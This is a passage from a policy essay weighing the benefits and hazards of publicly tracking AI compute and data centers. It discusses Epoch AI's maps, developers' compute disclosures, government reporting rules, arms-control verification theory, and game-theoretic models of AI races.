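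A competing company would use the map to infer its rivals' business plans. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts Google's site in Nebraska at 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 MW of IT power, and projects 904,000 H100-equivalents and 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028. Compute would grow about 4.5 times and power only 1.7 times, so the projection assumes much more efficient chips as well as a bigger site. A competitor could add up the figures for all of Google's mapped sites, estimate how much compute Google will have in 2028, and order chips and power to match. According to GlobeSt, Epoch AI's hub also tracks when each site starts work, first shows signs of drawing power and reaches one gigawatt. A competitor could use those dates to estimate roughly when Google's new compute will be ready. Some of the information is guesswork, since Epoch AI labels Google DeepMind's use of the Omaha site "speculative".

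Bostrom uses the term "competitiveness hazard" for the risk that a competitor gains from information in this way. This risk justifies secrecy only if the rival's reaction harms the public, for instance because the rival rushes the testing of a new model. A loss to Google does not necessarily do so. Companies routinely study each other, and customers may benefit if a rival builds more.

### Why a map can be riskier than its parts

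Public trackers could be dangerous even though they draw largely on public sources, because gathering the facts takes a lot of work. Anyone who downloads a list like the one Pilz and colleagues compiled can skip the months of searching and hand-checking behind it.

Verifying data center records removes false leads. The Federation of American Scientists notes that existing directories, including Data Center Map, Baxtel and an atlas from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, vary in completeness and accuracy. It values satellite images because they can independently confirm the information in a directory. Epoch AI says its team vets every data point. Residents benefit from that reliability, but so would an attacker, who might otherwise base a plan on an unfinished building.

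Combining facts can also reveal new ones. A permit may give the generator capacity at an address without naming the user. A news story may name the user but only the county, and a satellite image may show how far construction has got. Together they can show that a particular developer will have a certain amount of compute at a certain place by a certain date. A complete list also lets readers compare sites. The two largest sites on Epoch AI's map account for about 15% of the mapped IT power, a share nobody could calculate from the permits for those two sites alone. Under American secrecy rules, officials can sometimes classify a compilation for this reason, even if none of the facts in it is secret on its own.

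People trying to protect a system need the same compiled data. Patrick Quirk, who built a tool to collect data center locations for a commercial project and later published the results, wanted to find the single points of failure and the regions that losing one building would cut off. He published because hardly anyone was discussing these questions, and he argues that nobody can seriously assess a system's resilience without listing its parts. But an attacker would ask the same questions and might need an answer to only one of them.

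### How potent and how rare

The forum essay *Information hazards: Why you should care and what you can do* suggests that people deciding whether to publish information ask how large an effect it could have (its potency) and how rare it would be if they did not publish it. Publishing does little harm if everyone who might misuse the information already has it, or if nobody can do much with it.

Site addresses are often useful to an attacker, but they are easy to find. Google, for example, publishes a directory of its data centers. Detailed layouts are more useful and somewhat harder to get, because sharp satellite images cost money. National compute totals are sensitive for a different reason, because governments might react strongly to them. They are also fairly hard to find, since outsiders can only estimate them.

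Epoch AI has said that the largest sites were opaque before its hub opened. Supporters of public tracking can cite this to show how much the public gained, but critics can respond that information new to the public may also have been new to some attackers and competitors.

Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI told 404 Media that insiders have a lot of proprietary data and many other people do not. If so, the companies and governments best placed to act on the figures were much more likely than the public to have them already. They can often buy a commercial database or their own images. A free map would therefore help a major power least, and would be most useful to a hostile group with little money or skill, a smaller state without satellites, or a company that would never have paid for the data.

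The test can mislead if a publisher applies it to each fact separately. Every fact in a tracker may be easy to find while a checked, ranked and regularly updated collection of them is rare. The publisher has to ask how soon an adversary would otherwise have had a similar collection, and how good it would have been.

### What developers keep back

Many AI developers withhold how much compute they use for training. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omitted the model's size, hardware and training compute, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

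OpenAI still published a good deal about how compute affected the model's performance. To predict GPT-4's final loss, a measure of its prediction error, researchers trained smaller models with the same method and fitted the curve

L(C) = aC^b + c

where L is the loss after training with compute C, and a, b and c are constants. The prediction was accurate. But on the published graph OpenAI set GPT-4's compute to 1 and plotted the smaller models as fractions of it. Readers could see how much the loss fell as compute grew a thousandfold, but not how many operations any of the models took. With that one missing number, a competitor using similar methods could have estimated what each further improvement would cost.

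OpenAI's two reasons for secrecy, competition and safety, support different policies. Secrecy protects OpenAI from competitors, and it also protects everyone else if the figure would help others build dangerous models sooner. OpenAI didn't explain in the report how much each reason counted. Bostrom observes that policies restricting information have often served special interests, which is a reason to be wary when a company that profits from secrecy also calls it safe. OpenAI did plan to give more details to outside parties who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. It would have had less reason to do this if it were concerned only with its rivals.

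At the end of 2025, training compute was still among the subjects companies disclosed least about. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 questions about what they disclose. The average fell from 58 points in 2024 to just under 41, though some of the fall may come from changes to the questions and the companies scored. In 2024, several companies had revealed their training compute for the first time when asked to submit reports for the index.

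AI21 Labs reported a compute figure of 6 × 10^23 FLOP in 2024 and none in 2025. The 2024 figure was about one eight-hundredth of the estimate for Grok 4, so safety is an unlikely reason to withhold a number that small, although the company's newer model may have used more compute. Wan and colleagues think the large differences between companies' scores, such as IBM's 95 and xAI's 14, mostly reflect how much priority each company gives to transparency.

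Developers don't treat all compute data as dangerous. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's training compute but has disclosed its total capacity in gigawatts for several years running. A large total can impress investors and customers, and it is less likely to help rivals than a training figure. This selective disclosure fits a commercial motive at least as well as a concern for safety.

### Critics of the trackers and their replies

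Very few people have publicly argued that a particular tracker should withhold information. The clearest criticism of Epoch AI's compute publications for intensifying the AI race is a forum comment from 2022, and there is no well-known public criticism of its data center map on security grounds. Officials or companies may have objected in private.

The comment appeared under *Announcing Epoch* (Sevilla, Villalobos and colleagues, 2022), the post that introduced the institute. The post mentioned an article in The Economist that featured the founders' recently published data on the training compute of more than 100 models. A user called "ofer" noted that the article was titled "The blessings of scale" and warned that getting many people more excited about building ever larger models could be counterproductive. The user asked how Epoch decided what to analyse and how to present it, but did not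 claim that the article had done more harm than good.

Jaime Sevilla, one of the founders, replied that any staff member could object to a planned publication. The staff would then discuss it and not publish if they concluded the harm outweighed the benefits. If they couldn't agree, they would consult trusted partners. The staff also shared some unpublished work privately, case by case.

When asked how often this had changed anything, Sevilla recalled three in-depth discussions of particular publications, none of which led to a substantive change. He also recalled at least three occasions when Epoch dropped a project or edited something out of an article, partly to avoid drawing attention to a topic. Bostrom calls this kind of risk an attention hazard. Outsiders can't easily judge how well Epoch guarded against it, because they don't know what Epoch left out. Sevilla thought it was bad policy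 to ask organisations whether they had secret projects, since they might have to lie.

Sevilla argued that talking about scale was unlikely to make the major companies invest much more, because they already had huge incentives to invest. He also thought that people worried about AI safety had become too reluctant to discuss scale openly, and would benefit from the best available estimates. This is a serious answer to the fear that training compute figures speed up the leading companies. It doesn't address attackers or smugglers, who were hardly at issue in 2022, more than three years before Epoch AI opened its data center hub.

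## The case for publishing totals and holding back details

The harms and benefits of tracking come from partly different data, so a publisher can try to withhold the most damaging details while keeping most of the benefit. This approach, called partial disclosure, means publishing totals or delayed figures and either withholding the details or giving them only to a government.

Voters and treaty negotiators mostly need total compute stocks, which a publisher can give without naming any building. Residents need figures for the site near them, so totals serve them much less well. Anyone who defends partial disclosure has to decide whether to make an exception for the details about ownership, water and power that residents ask for.

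### Blurring the figures

Publishing one total for a country or company hides where its chips are and whether they can work together. Chinese computing zones sometimes report a single capacity for several campuses, which made it hard for Pilz and colleagues to identify the individual machines. They left out 30,000 H20 chips that the Chinese developer DeepSeek probably owns, because they didn't know whether the chips were in one place. Whether chips are in one place may be starting to matter less, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both trained large models on chips spread over several campuses.

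Rounding a site's capacity from "946 MW" to "about 1 GW" loses little information, given Epoch AI's margin of error. But it also protects little, because an attacker cares whether a site is among the largest, not about its exact capacity. Vaguer figures hide more. Amazon's cloud business once described its clusters as having "more than 4,000" Nvidia A100s, and the cloud company Vultr advertised "thousands" of a rival chip from AMD, so Pilz and colleagues had to guess the real numbers. Rounding coarse enough to hide a cluster's size from competitors will usually hide it from the public too.

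Unless governments restrict satellite images, publishing the county of a very large campus reveals almost as much as publishing its address. Epoch AI's analysts needed only the county to find Amazon's Mississippi sites in such images. Naming only the country would hide more, but then grid planners and residents could not use the data.

The value of delaying publication depends on who reads the figures. The leading clusters became about 2.5 times as fast each year between 2019 and 2025, so a year-old figure for the leader is too low by a factor of about 2.5, and a six-month-old figure by about 1.6. Such a delay would hinder a competitor trying to match a rival's next chip order, but would barely change a chart of six years' growth. It would do little to prevent a physical attack, because a finished building stays where it is. Delaying publication until construction ends could still protect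 equipment from tampering before it is installed. But a treaty partner might then learn of a breach only after the new machines are running.

### How Pilz and colleagues handled China

Pilz and colleagues withheld their Chinese sources but published most of what they learned from them. Their paper gives China's share of the computing speed in the dataset (about 15%, against 75% for the United States), the combined speed of the Chinese systems in each year from 2020 to 2024, and the number of new systems each year. It doesn't explain how the researchers found those systems, except to say that two analysts who read Chinese ran targeted searches. One entry in the list of sources reads only "Published compilations of Chinese AI supercomputers", with a note that the details are redacted. The researchers also avoided identifying individual Chinese systems in the paper.

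Their reason was that Chinese websites cited in earlier public reports had been redacted or replaced with malware. They call their own redaction a precaution, cite one 2023 source for the claim and describe no particular case. They were concerned about the evidence, since a page that disappears is lost to later researchers, and one that carries malware can infect the computer of anyone who follows the citation. Hiding the machines' addresses while still citing the pages would not have prevented either problem.

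Readers can request the method from Pilz, which lets other specialists check the work without making the sources public. But Pilz decides who gets access, and the paper gives no criteria for that decision.

Withholding details makes the comparison between countries harder to check. For the general search, Pilz and colleagues publish the search phrases, the time windows and the instructions given to the language model, so an outsider could repeat it. For China, readers have to trust that the search was about as thorough. Pilz and colleagues estimate that they captured 10–20% of the computing speed in each country. If they found 20% of the American total and 10% of the Chinese one, the true American lead would be 2.5 to 1 instead of the 5 to 1 in the dataset. If the coverage were reversed, the lead would be 10 to 1.

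The researchers checked the dataset's Chinese total against an outside estimate. The research firm IDC had put China's combined 16-bit speed at 7.25 × 10^20 FLOP/s for 2024, and the dataset held 1.46 × 10^20, or 20% of that. In the previous four years, the share was between 10% and 14%. The comparison makes a gross error less likely, but it sets one estimate against another, and neither comes with a list of machines that a reader could inspect.

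### Confidential reports to governments

A government can demand precise figures and keep them secret, so competitors don't see one another's positions. That may make a race safer, because in at least one formal model teams take more risks when they know where their rivals stand. The United States tried this kind of confidential reporting for a little over a year.

In Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, President Biden told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing powerful models that could threaten national security. Anyone who acquired or held a very large cluster would also have to report its existence, location and total computing power. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, sent developers a mandatory survey in January 2024. That September, in the Federal Register (2024), it proposed requiring quarterly reports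 on current activities and those planned for the next six months.

The proposed rule applied to training runs of more than 10^26 operations and to clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, if their internal network was fast enough. The cluster threshold equals about 50,000 H100s in 8-bit arithmetic or 100,000 in 16-bit, and the rule did not specify which precision to use. The bureau thought at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds.

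The Defense Production Act, the law behind the rule, forbids publishing such reports unless the president decides that withholding them would be contrary to the national defense. Secrecy has its own risk, because the bureau would have held a verified list of the largest American clusters in one place. The bureau called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to store it.

The bureau also relied on public tracking to work out whom its confidential system would cover. It cited an Epoch AI post on large-scale models to show that hardly any existing model would cross the training threshold.

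The Biden administration never finalized the rule, according to *Trump's Week One Actions on AI*, an explainer by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025). IAPP's *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order* reported that rulemaking under the order and the requirement to submit safety test results stopped the same day. The survey answers were confidential, so the public got no figures from the effort. Anyone can keep a copy of a public dataset, even if it later goes out of date.

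The European Union still requires reports on training compute. Under its AI Act of 2024, a company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU must document the computing resources used to train it, such as the number of operations, along with the training time and the known or estimated energy use. The company must give this to the European Commission's AI Office on request, though the Act exempts some openly released models. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks. These duties began in August 2025, and fines for breaking them became possible a year later.

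The Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information in these reports. It also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. A listing suggests that a model passed the threshold without revealing by how much, so it works like very coarse rounding. The duties apply to models, so they don't give officials a map of a company's data centers or a count of its chips.

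Several American initiatives in 2026 have also focused on models. A June executive order does not compel companies to share information about their latest models (Axios, *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026). A House bill introduced that month would require developers to report dangerous capabilities (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026). By mid-September, House committees had approved 11 AI bills, including one with transparency and outside-audit requirements, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

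Later that month, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord that includes independent audits, according to The Straits Times (*Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). In October, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that firms disclose how they use AI to build new models (DiMolfetta, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, 2026).

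Secrecy can cover the rules as well as the data. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Without access to the rules, the public can't judge what companies are supposed to tell the government.

### The trade-off between checking and security

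Governments have long faced a similar problem with weapons. Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that the main obstacle to limiting arms is what they call the transparency–security trade-off. An inspection that reveals enough to prove compliance may also reveal enough to help an attack.

Their model has two states. State B can secretly invest in arms, and state A tries to detect it. If A catches B, A withdraws the concessions it had offered in return for restraint. In slightly simplified notation, B has no reason to cheat in secret if

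δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that B's effort succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that A detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the most that A can offer B for complying, G is B's gain from the new arms compared with being caught and punished, k is the cost of the effort, and δ is the weight the states give to the next period. The left side is the reward B expects to lose by cheating, either because A detects the effort or because the effort succeeds and A sees the new arms, and the right side is what B expects to gain.

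This inequality sets a minimum level of monitoring, which rises when B can arm quickly or would gain a lot. If A can reach it with spies and satellites alone, the two states can make a deal without inspections. Otherwise B has to open up. But openness also shows A where B is weak, and beyond some level A would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep the deal. An agreement with inspections is possible only if

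τ_min ≤ τ ≤ τ_max

When the minimum monitoring needed to verify compliance exceeds the maximum a state can safely accept, no agreement is possible, even if both states would be better off with one. Coe and Vaynman show that without this trade-off between transparency and security, some level of monitoring would always make a deal possible.

By 1996 Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, yet it continued to obstruct inspectors. The sites it guarded most closely included Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the agency that both concealed weapons programmes and protected Saddam. The United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq was protecting its leader rather than hidden weapons, and that the incomplete inspections contributed to the 2003 war.

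Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could easily see it in the dockyard. They failed to limit aircraft because factories for civilian planes could quickly switch to bombers. Governments would have needed inspectors, and Britain feared what inspectors would find.

Better inspection methods can ease the trade-off. In the 1980s the United States proposed sending inspectors to almost any missile site at any time, then realised it could not accept the same terms itself. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles relied on narrower inspections. At one factory, inspectors could use a sensor to check whether a departing missile was a banned type without learning the design of other missiles.

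The theory fits Coe and Vaynman's cases well, even though the cases differ widely in period and type of weapon. But the trade-off is probably not the whole explanation, since domestic politics also affects arms control. In a later book, Vaynman argues that domestic political upheaval can make rivals more willing to sign agreements, some with light monitoring and some with intensive verification.

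### Do compute totals escape the trade-off?

Like a battleship, a gigawatt data center is hard to hide and slow to build. In the model, slow building means a low λ, so weaker monitoring is enough. But AI chips in the same building can serve both civilian and military users, as aircraft factories could. To verify a limit on military AI alone, inspectors would have to see what the chips were doing. They could verify a limit on all AI chips just by counting them, but that limit would also restrict hospitals and software companies. Coe and Vaynman similarly argue that in the interwar years, a ban on all motor vehicles would have been easier to verify than a ban on military ones, but would have badly hurt the civilian economy.

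Publishing only a national total avoids the most obvious danger, because it doesn't show an attacker where to aim a missile, but it can still expose weakness. The British Admiralty opposed inspection in 1932 partly because stocks of war material had "dwindled to a dangerously low level" and Britain was safe only while other countries didn't know. Even a total would have revealed that shortage. A government with less AI compute than its rivals believe would have the same reason to refuse an honest count, and one with more than they believe might fear that the count would provoke them to build more.

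Readers can also work out details from totals by subtraction. Coe and Vaynman warn that even voluntary reports may allow unintended inferences. Suppose a company reports 2 million H100-equivalents, and public maps account for 1.7 million. Readers then know that the other 300,000 are somewhere else. If the total rises by 250,000 in a quarter when the company opened only one site, they know roughly how big that site is. Annual figures that combine several companies would reveal less but would be useless for holding any one company to account.

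According to Coe and Vaynman, the trade-off is milder where civilian firms own the sites and a free press already reports on them. That gives data centers one advantage over missile factories, though the description fits most American data centers better than Chinese ones. Even in American data centers, an inspector counting chips may see the network, the security arrangements and the names of customers, and companies would worry about the theft of their models.

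### Believing a total without seeing the sites

Epoch AI relied on a picture of one site, Colossus 2, to correct Musk's gigawatt claim. If xAI had published only a company-wide total and outsiders had been unable to examine its buildings, the error would have been much harder to detect.

Chip sales allow a rough check on published totals without revealing where data centers are. Pilz and colleagues found public estimates implying that Nvidia had made between 2.5 and 4.5 million H100s by the end of 2024. Google's production was even harder to estimate because it did not sell its TPUs, so they arrived at more than 4 million by taking an estimate for 2023 and assuming that production in 2024 was about the same. Figures like these can support the claim that the United States has several times as much AI compute as China, but they couldn't show whether a country had exceeded a treaty limit by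 20%.

An independent inspector could narrow the gap by seeing the details and publishing only a verdict. Coe and Vaynman think such a third party could in principle avoid the trade-off altogether, if both sides trust it to report cheating and keep everything else secret. The CIA's penetration of the inspections in Iraq shows why they might not trust it.

The inspector would not have to visit every building. Suppose a company confidentially declares 50 sites and understates the number of chips at five of them. An inspector who counts the chips at ten randomly chosen sites has a 69% chance of visiting at least one of the five. But if the company left those five sites off its list, the visits would find nothing wrong. Somebody would still have to search permits and satellite images for undeclared buildings, as public trackers do now.

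## Does knowing a rival's position make developers less careful?

One reason for keeping compute totals confidential is the fear that developers will cut corners on safety once they can see how close their rivals are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) supports this fear with a mathematical model of a race to create the first powerful AI, in which teams can become more dangerous as they learn more about one another. Later models have shown that this happens only under particular conditions, and that in some races rivals slow down only if they can see each other's progress.

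### A race in which safety costs speed

In the model, each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and µ. A team can't change its capability and chooses only its level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

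The smaller µ is, the more easily a weak team can catch up by dropping precautions. When µ is 10, a team that drops every precaution gains one point on a ten-point scale, which seldom changes the winner. When µ is 0.5 and the strongest possible team keeps all its precautions, the weakest possible team can win by dropping its own.

Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams, or how much a team loses if another team wins safely. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's safe victory is as bad for it as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing only its own choice. This equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

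Suppose that two teams know nobody's capability, not even their own. They choose the same safety level and each win half the time. If one of them lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − (1 − e)s, or es, so the team gains εes/µ. It also loses ε/2, because its AI is now slightly more dangerous in the half of races it would have won anyway. Gain and loss balance when

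s = µ ÷ 2e

or at s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1.

If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, a strong team can expect to win and can afford precautions, while a weak team has more reason to gamble. With two teams, the equilibrium is

s = c ÷ (1 + e)

again up to a maximum of 1. The more capable team always wins, so a reckless winner emerges only when both teams are weak.

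If everyone knows every capability, only the gap between the top two teams matters. Call this gap Δ. To overtake, the second team has to set its safety more than Δ below the leader's, so winning is worth at most s − Δ to it, where s is the leader's safety. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. Overtaking pays only if s − Δ is greater than (1 − e)s, which happens when s is greater than Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses

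s = Δ ÷ e

up to a maximum of 1. With more safety than that, the leader would tempt its rival to overtake. With less, it would run extra risks in a race it was going to win anyway.

For instance, a leader that is 0.3 ahead when enmity is 0.6 chooses a safety level of 0.5. Its rival could overtake only by going below 0.2, and winning that way would be worth at most 0.2 to it. Staying behind is worth 0.4 × 0.5, also 0.2, so the rival has no reason to try. If the lead shrank to 0.03, the leader's safety level would fall to 0.05, and the race would end in disaster 95% of the time.

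### Two examples with opposite results

Averaging over all the capabilities that chance might assign gives the overall probability of disaster. The formulas give these results for two teams:

| Enmity and range of capability | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, µ = 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 5/12 |
| e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 1/2 | 7/9 | 2/3 |

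With full enmity and µ = 2, teams that know neither side's capability choose complete safety. When each team knows only its own capability, it sets its safety at half that capability. The better of two random capabilities averages two-thirds of µ, or 4/3, so the winner's safety averages 2/3 and the risk of disaster is 1/3. When both capabilities are public, the winner's safety equals its lead, up to a maximum of 1. Without that cap, average safety would still be 2/3, because the lead averages a third of µ. With it, the part of a lead above 1 can't offset the low safety in close races, so average safety falls to 7/12 and the risk of disaster rises to 5/12.

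When enmity and µ are both 0.5, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge. A team that knows only its own capability sets its safety at that capability divided by 1.5, so the winner's safety averages 2/9 and the risk is 7/9. With public knowledge, the leader sets its safety at twice its lead. The lead averages 1/6, so safety averages 1/3 and the risk is 2/3. A leader that knows its lead can use all of it for safety, instead of having to allow for a rival just behind it.

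The formulas make public knowledge safer than private knowledge whenever µ is below e and e is below 1, however many teams take part. Private knowledge becomes relatively safer as capability matters more. With full enmity and µ = 10, two teams run a 1.3% risk of disaster if each knows only its own capability and a 9.7% risk if each also knows the other's. The risk is higher under public knowledge because a reckless winner then requires only two teams of similar capability, which is much more common than the two weak teams required under private knowledge.

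In the model, disaster is least likely when no company knows any capability, including its own. Companies already know how many chips they own, so a tracker that published their rivals' totals would move them from private knowledge towards public knowledge. The model does not show in general whether that shift raises the risk.

The case against publishing may be stronger for training compute than for the number of chips a rival owns. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI research in 2013 was close to the case in their model where nobody knows anything, because organisations knew their own resources but not how hard AI was or which routes led there. When the compute behind a new ability is published, that ignorance shrinks, because every developer learns something about what its own chips could achieve. In the model, teams learning their own capability always makes the race more dangerous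 on average.

### When luck can decide the race

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score is certain to win, but research is rarely so predictable. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of the model, replace the teams with two states, and let the weaker one win sometimes. A state's chance of winning is

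P = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × lead))

where the lead is the state's score minus its rival's, exp is the exponential function, and m is decisiveness, or how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. A state with a lead of 0.1 wins about 52% of the time when m is 1, 65% when m is 6 and 99% when m is 50.

States have little reason to cut corners on safety when decisiveness is low, because doing so barely improves their chances of winning. When rivals are tied, a small cut in safety raises the chance of winning by m/4 times the size of the cut, where m is decisiveness, so halving decisiveness halves the gain. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that when capabilities are private or unknown, the risk of disaster, unless it is zero, always rises with decisiveness.

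Making capabilities public then has two opposing effects. States that learn they are far apart compete less, since the one behind has little hope of winning and the one ahead can be careful with little risk of losing. States that learn they are close cut safety sharply, because giving up a little safety could decide the race. As decisiveness falls, closely matched states become careful more quickly than states that can't see each other's capabilities, so the first effect eventually outweighs the second.

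Public knowledge is the more dangerous condition only when decisiveness and enmity are both high. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with µ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, it becomes more dangerous when decisiveness (m) reaches 6. At that level, a state that dropped all its precautions would beat an equally capable, fully careful rival 99.8% of the time.

Even in such a race, publicity can add very little risk. As decisiveness grows without limit, the model becomes the 2013 one. With the same µ and enmity, the risk is then about 49.5% under both private and public knowledge, with a difference of less than a hundredth of a percentage point. If neither state knew its own or its rival's capability, the risk would be 20%.

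Nobody has measured decisiveness for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high when a technology builds on an existing one and researchers can see how effort turns into success, and low when they must search widely for an idea that works. OpenAI accurately forecast GPT-4's loss from much smaller models, which suggests that some AI progress is predictable in this sense. But a company can predict its own model's loss without knowing whether that model will beat a rival's, so this is weak evidence that the race as a whole is decisive.

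Emery-Xu and colleagues also illustrate their results with historical cases, one for each combination of private or public knowledge and a wide or narrow gap. Four cases chosen as illustrations can show that the mechanism is possible, but not how often it operates.

A wide gap may not make a hostile state more careful. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models when rival states deploy a technology before they have learned to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is not very capable, the trailing state avoids the risky technology unless it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues, summarising an earlier version of the paper, report that a larger gap raises the risk when enmity is high. By this logic, publishing the roughly sevenfold American lead in compute could make a Chinese government more cautious if it would merely dislike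 losing, but more willing to take risks if it expected an American victory to be a catastrophe.

Both the 2013 model and the basic version of its successor assume that only the winner can cause a disaster, but in AI, a company that comes second may also release a dangerous system. When Emery-Xu and colleagues make the risk depend on the loser's precautions too, the race becomes more dangerous regardless of what the states know, because each state bears the full burden of its own precautions but shares the benefit with its rival.

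### Rivals who would both rather slow down

In these models, each side chooses its safety once and can't react to what the other does. Real developers compete for years and can respond to a rival's restraint by holding back too, provided they can see it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that keep adjusting their speed of development, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Safety research raises the safe level of capability at a steady speed g, between 0 and 1. A disaster can happen only while the more advanced firm is above that level, and it permanently ends both firms' profits.

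The firms can avoid all risk by pacing, which means advancing together at speed g. Whether they do so depends on the hazard, the rate at which disasters occur once a firm is above the safe level. Suppose a firm's profit rises at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's. If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain pacing, because either would gain by racing. If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing at every opportunity is not. Between these values, both are equilibria, so two firms that would be better off pacing may race because each expects the other to.

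Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm's newest capabilities stay hidden until it deploys them, after a delay L. A firm meant to be pacing can now race for a time L before its rival finds out, gaining a lead of L(1 − g). The rival can race in response but can't catch up. In the middle range of hazards, pacing survives only if L is at most some limit L*.

The limit is easy to calculate when the hazard is constant above the safe level. With α = 2, β = 1, a discount rate of 3, g = 0.5 and a hazard of 0.8, L* is about 0.35, roughly the time a racing firm would need to double its profits if its rival stood still. If the hazard is 0.6 instead, L* is about 0.09, enough time for profits to rise by only a fifth. Each firm therefore has to learn sooner that the other has broken away when the hazard is lower.

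Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress before deployment, for example by letting an outside evaluator such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, work inside the company. A compute tracker would be a poor substitute. The largest clusters have had much more capacity than the largest training runs needed, so a developer could speed up a great deal without constructing any new buildings. A tracker would be more useful for detecting a long-term build-up or checking a promise to stop building.

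In an earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, the same economists (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) model firms that can stop for good but can't slow down. They show that if each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. A firm is willing to stop there because its rival will notice and then prefer to stop too. If firms learn of a stop too slowly, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops, which makes an eventual disaster certain.

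However, a partial improvement in transparency could be worse than none. Suppose each firm suspects that its rival may be reckless enough never to stop. A firm that can quickly detect whether its rival has stopped loses little by continuing a bit longer while it waits for proof. When the firms trust each other moderately, better detection can therefore eliminate an equilibrium in which both would have stopped immediately, and only much better detection restores it.

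These results differ from those of Armstrong and colleagues mainly because the firms can respond to each other. In a single round, learning that a rival is close only adds pressure, but over many rounds, a firm that can see its rival holding back has a reason to do the same. Public compute data would be more useful to developers who were already trying to coordinate than to those who don't intend to slow down.

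### Safety warnings as news of progress

A developer can also reveal its position without meaning to. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that has found verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability and must decide whether to publish it. Publishing helps defenders, who can patch software or tighten access. But dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so a rival that reads the warning may infer that it is falling behind, even if the warning contains no technical details.

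The confirmed danger makes rushing riskier for the rival, while the sender's possible lead makes catching up more valuable. The rival also has to consider that laboratories with a real lead keep quiet more often, because they have the most to lose from being chased. If it sped up after every warning, so many advanced laboratories would keep quiet that speeding up would no longer be worthwhile. In a wide range of cases, the rival therefore speeds up after only some warnings.

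In Ding's numerical example, 70% of the laboratories with dangerous findings are advanced, and the rival gains from speeding up only if there is at least a 60% chance that the laboratory it is chasing is advanced. Advanced laboratories publish about 18% of their dangerous findings, and the others publish about 28%. As a result, exactly 60% of these published warnings come from advanced laboratories, and the rival speeds up after 60.61% of the warnings.

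Ding then lets laboratories warn defenders through a confidential channel that the rival can't observe. This channel reaches fewer defenders, so the reward for using it is 0.25 units smaller than the reward for publishing. An advanced laboratory loses 3 units if the rival chases it. If the rival gave chase after more than 8.33% of public warnings (0.25 ÷ 3), every advanced laboratory would report confidentially. Only less advanced laboratories would still publish, and the rival would have no reason to chase them. The rival therefore settles on giving chase after 8.33% of public warnings.

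Advanced laboratories still issue 60% of the public warnings, so someone who looked only at those warnings would miss the change. Laboratories also report more of their findings once they have a choice of channels. In the example, warnings reduce accident risk by 0.159 percentage points, up from 0.024.

Without a confidential channel, rewarding publication can raise the risk of an accident. A higher reward persuades more laboratories to publish warnings, but it also leads the rival to speed up more often. When Ding raises the return to publishing from 4 units to 7, the rival speeds up after every warning, and warnings increase the risk instead of reducing it. If laboratories get no outside reward, voluntary warnings always reduce the risk in the model, because a laboratory that shares in the harm from an accident would not publish if it expected the rival's pursuit to do more damage than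 the defenders could prevent.

All these numbers are illustrative. Public tracking also differs from a voluntary warning in two ways. Analysts publish a company's compute whether or not the company wants them to, so its rivals have less reason to discount the news. In Ding's example, if an authority published dangerous findings at random, the rival would speed up after every one. A chip count also contains no evidence of danger that would make rushing look riskier. Both differences suggest that a tracker could make a rival speed up more than a warning would, if the figures were new to the rival and informative about progress.

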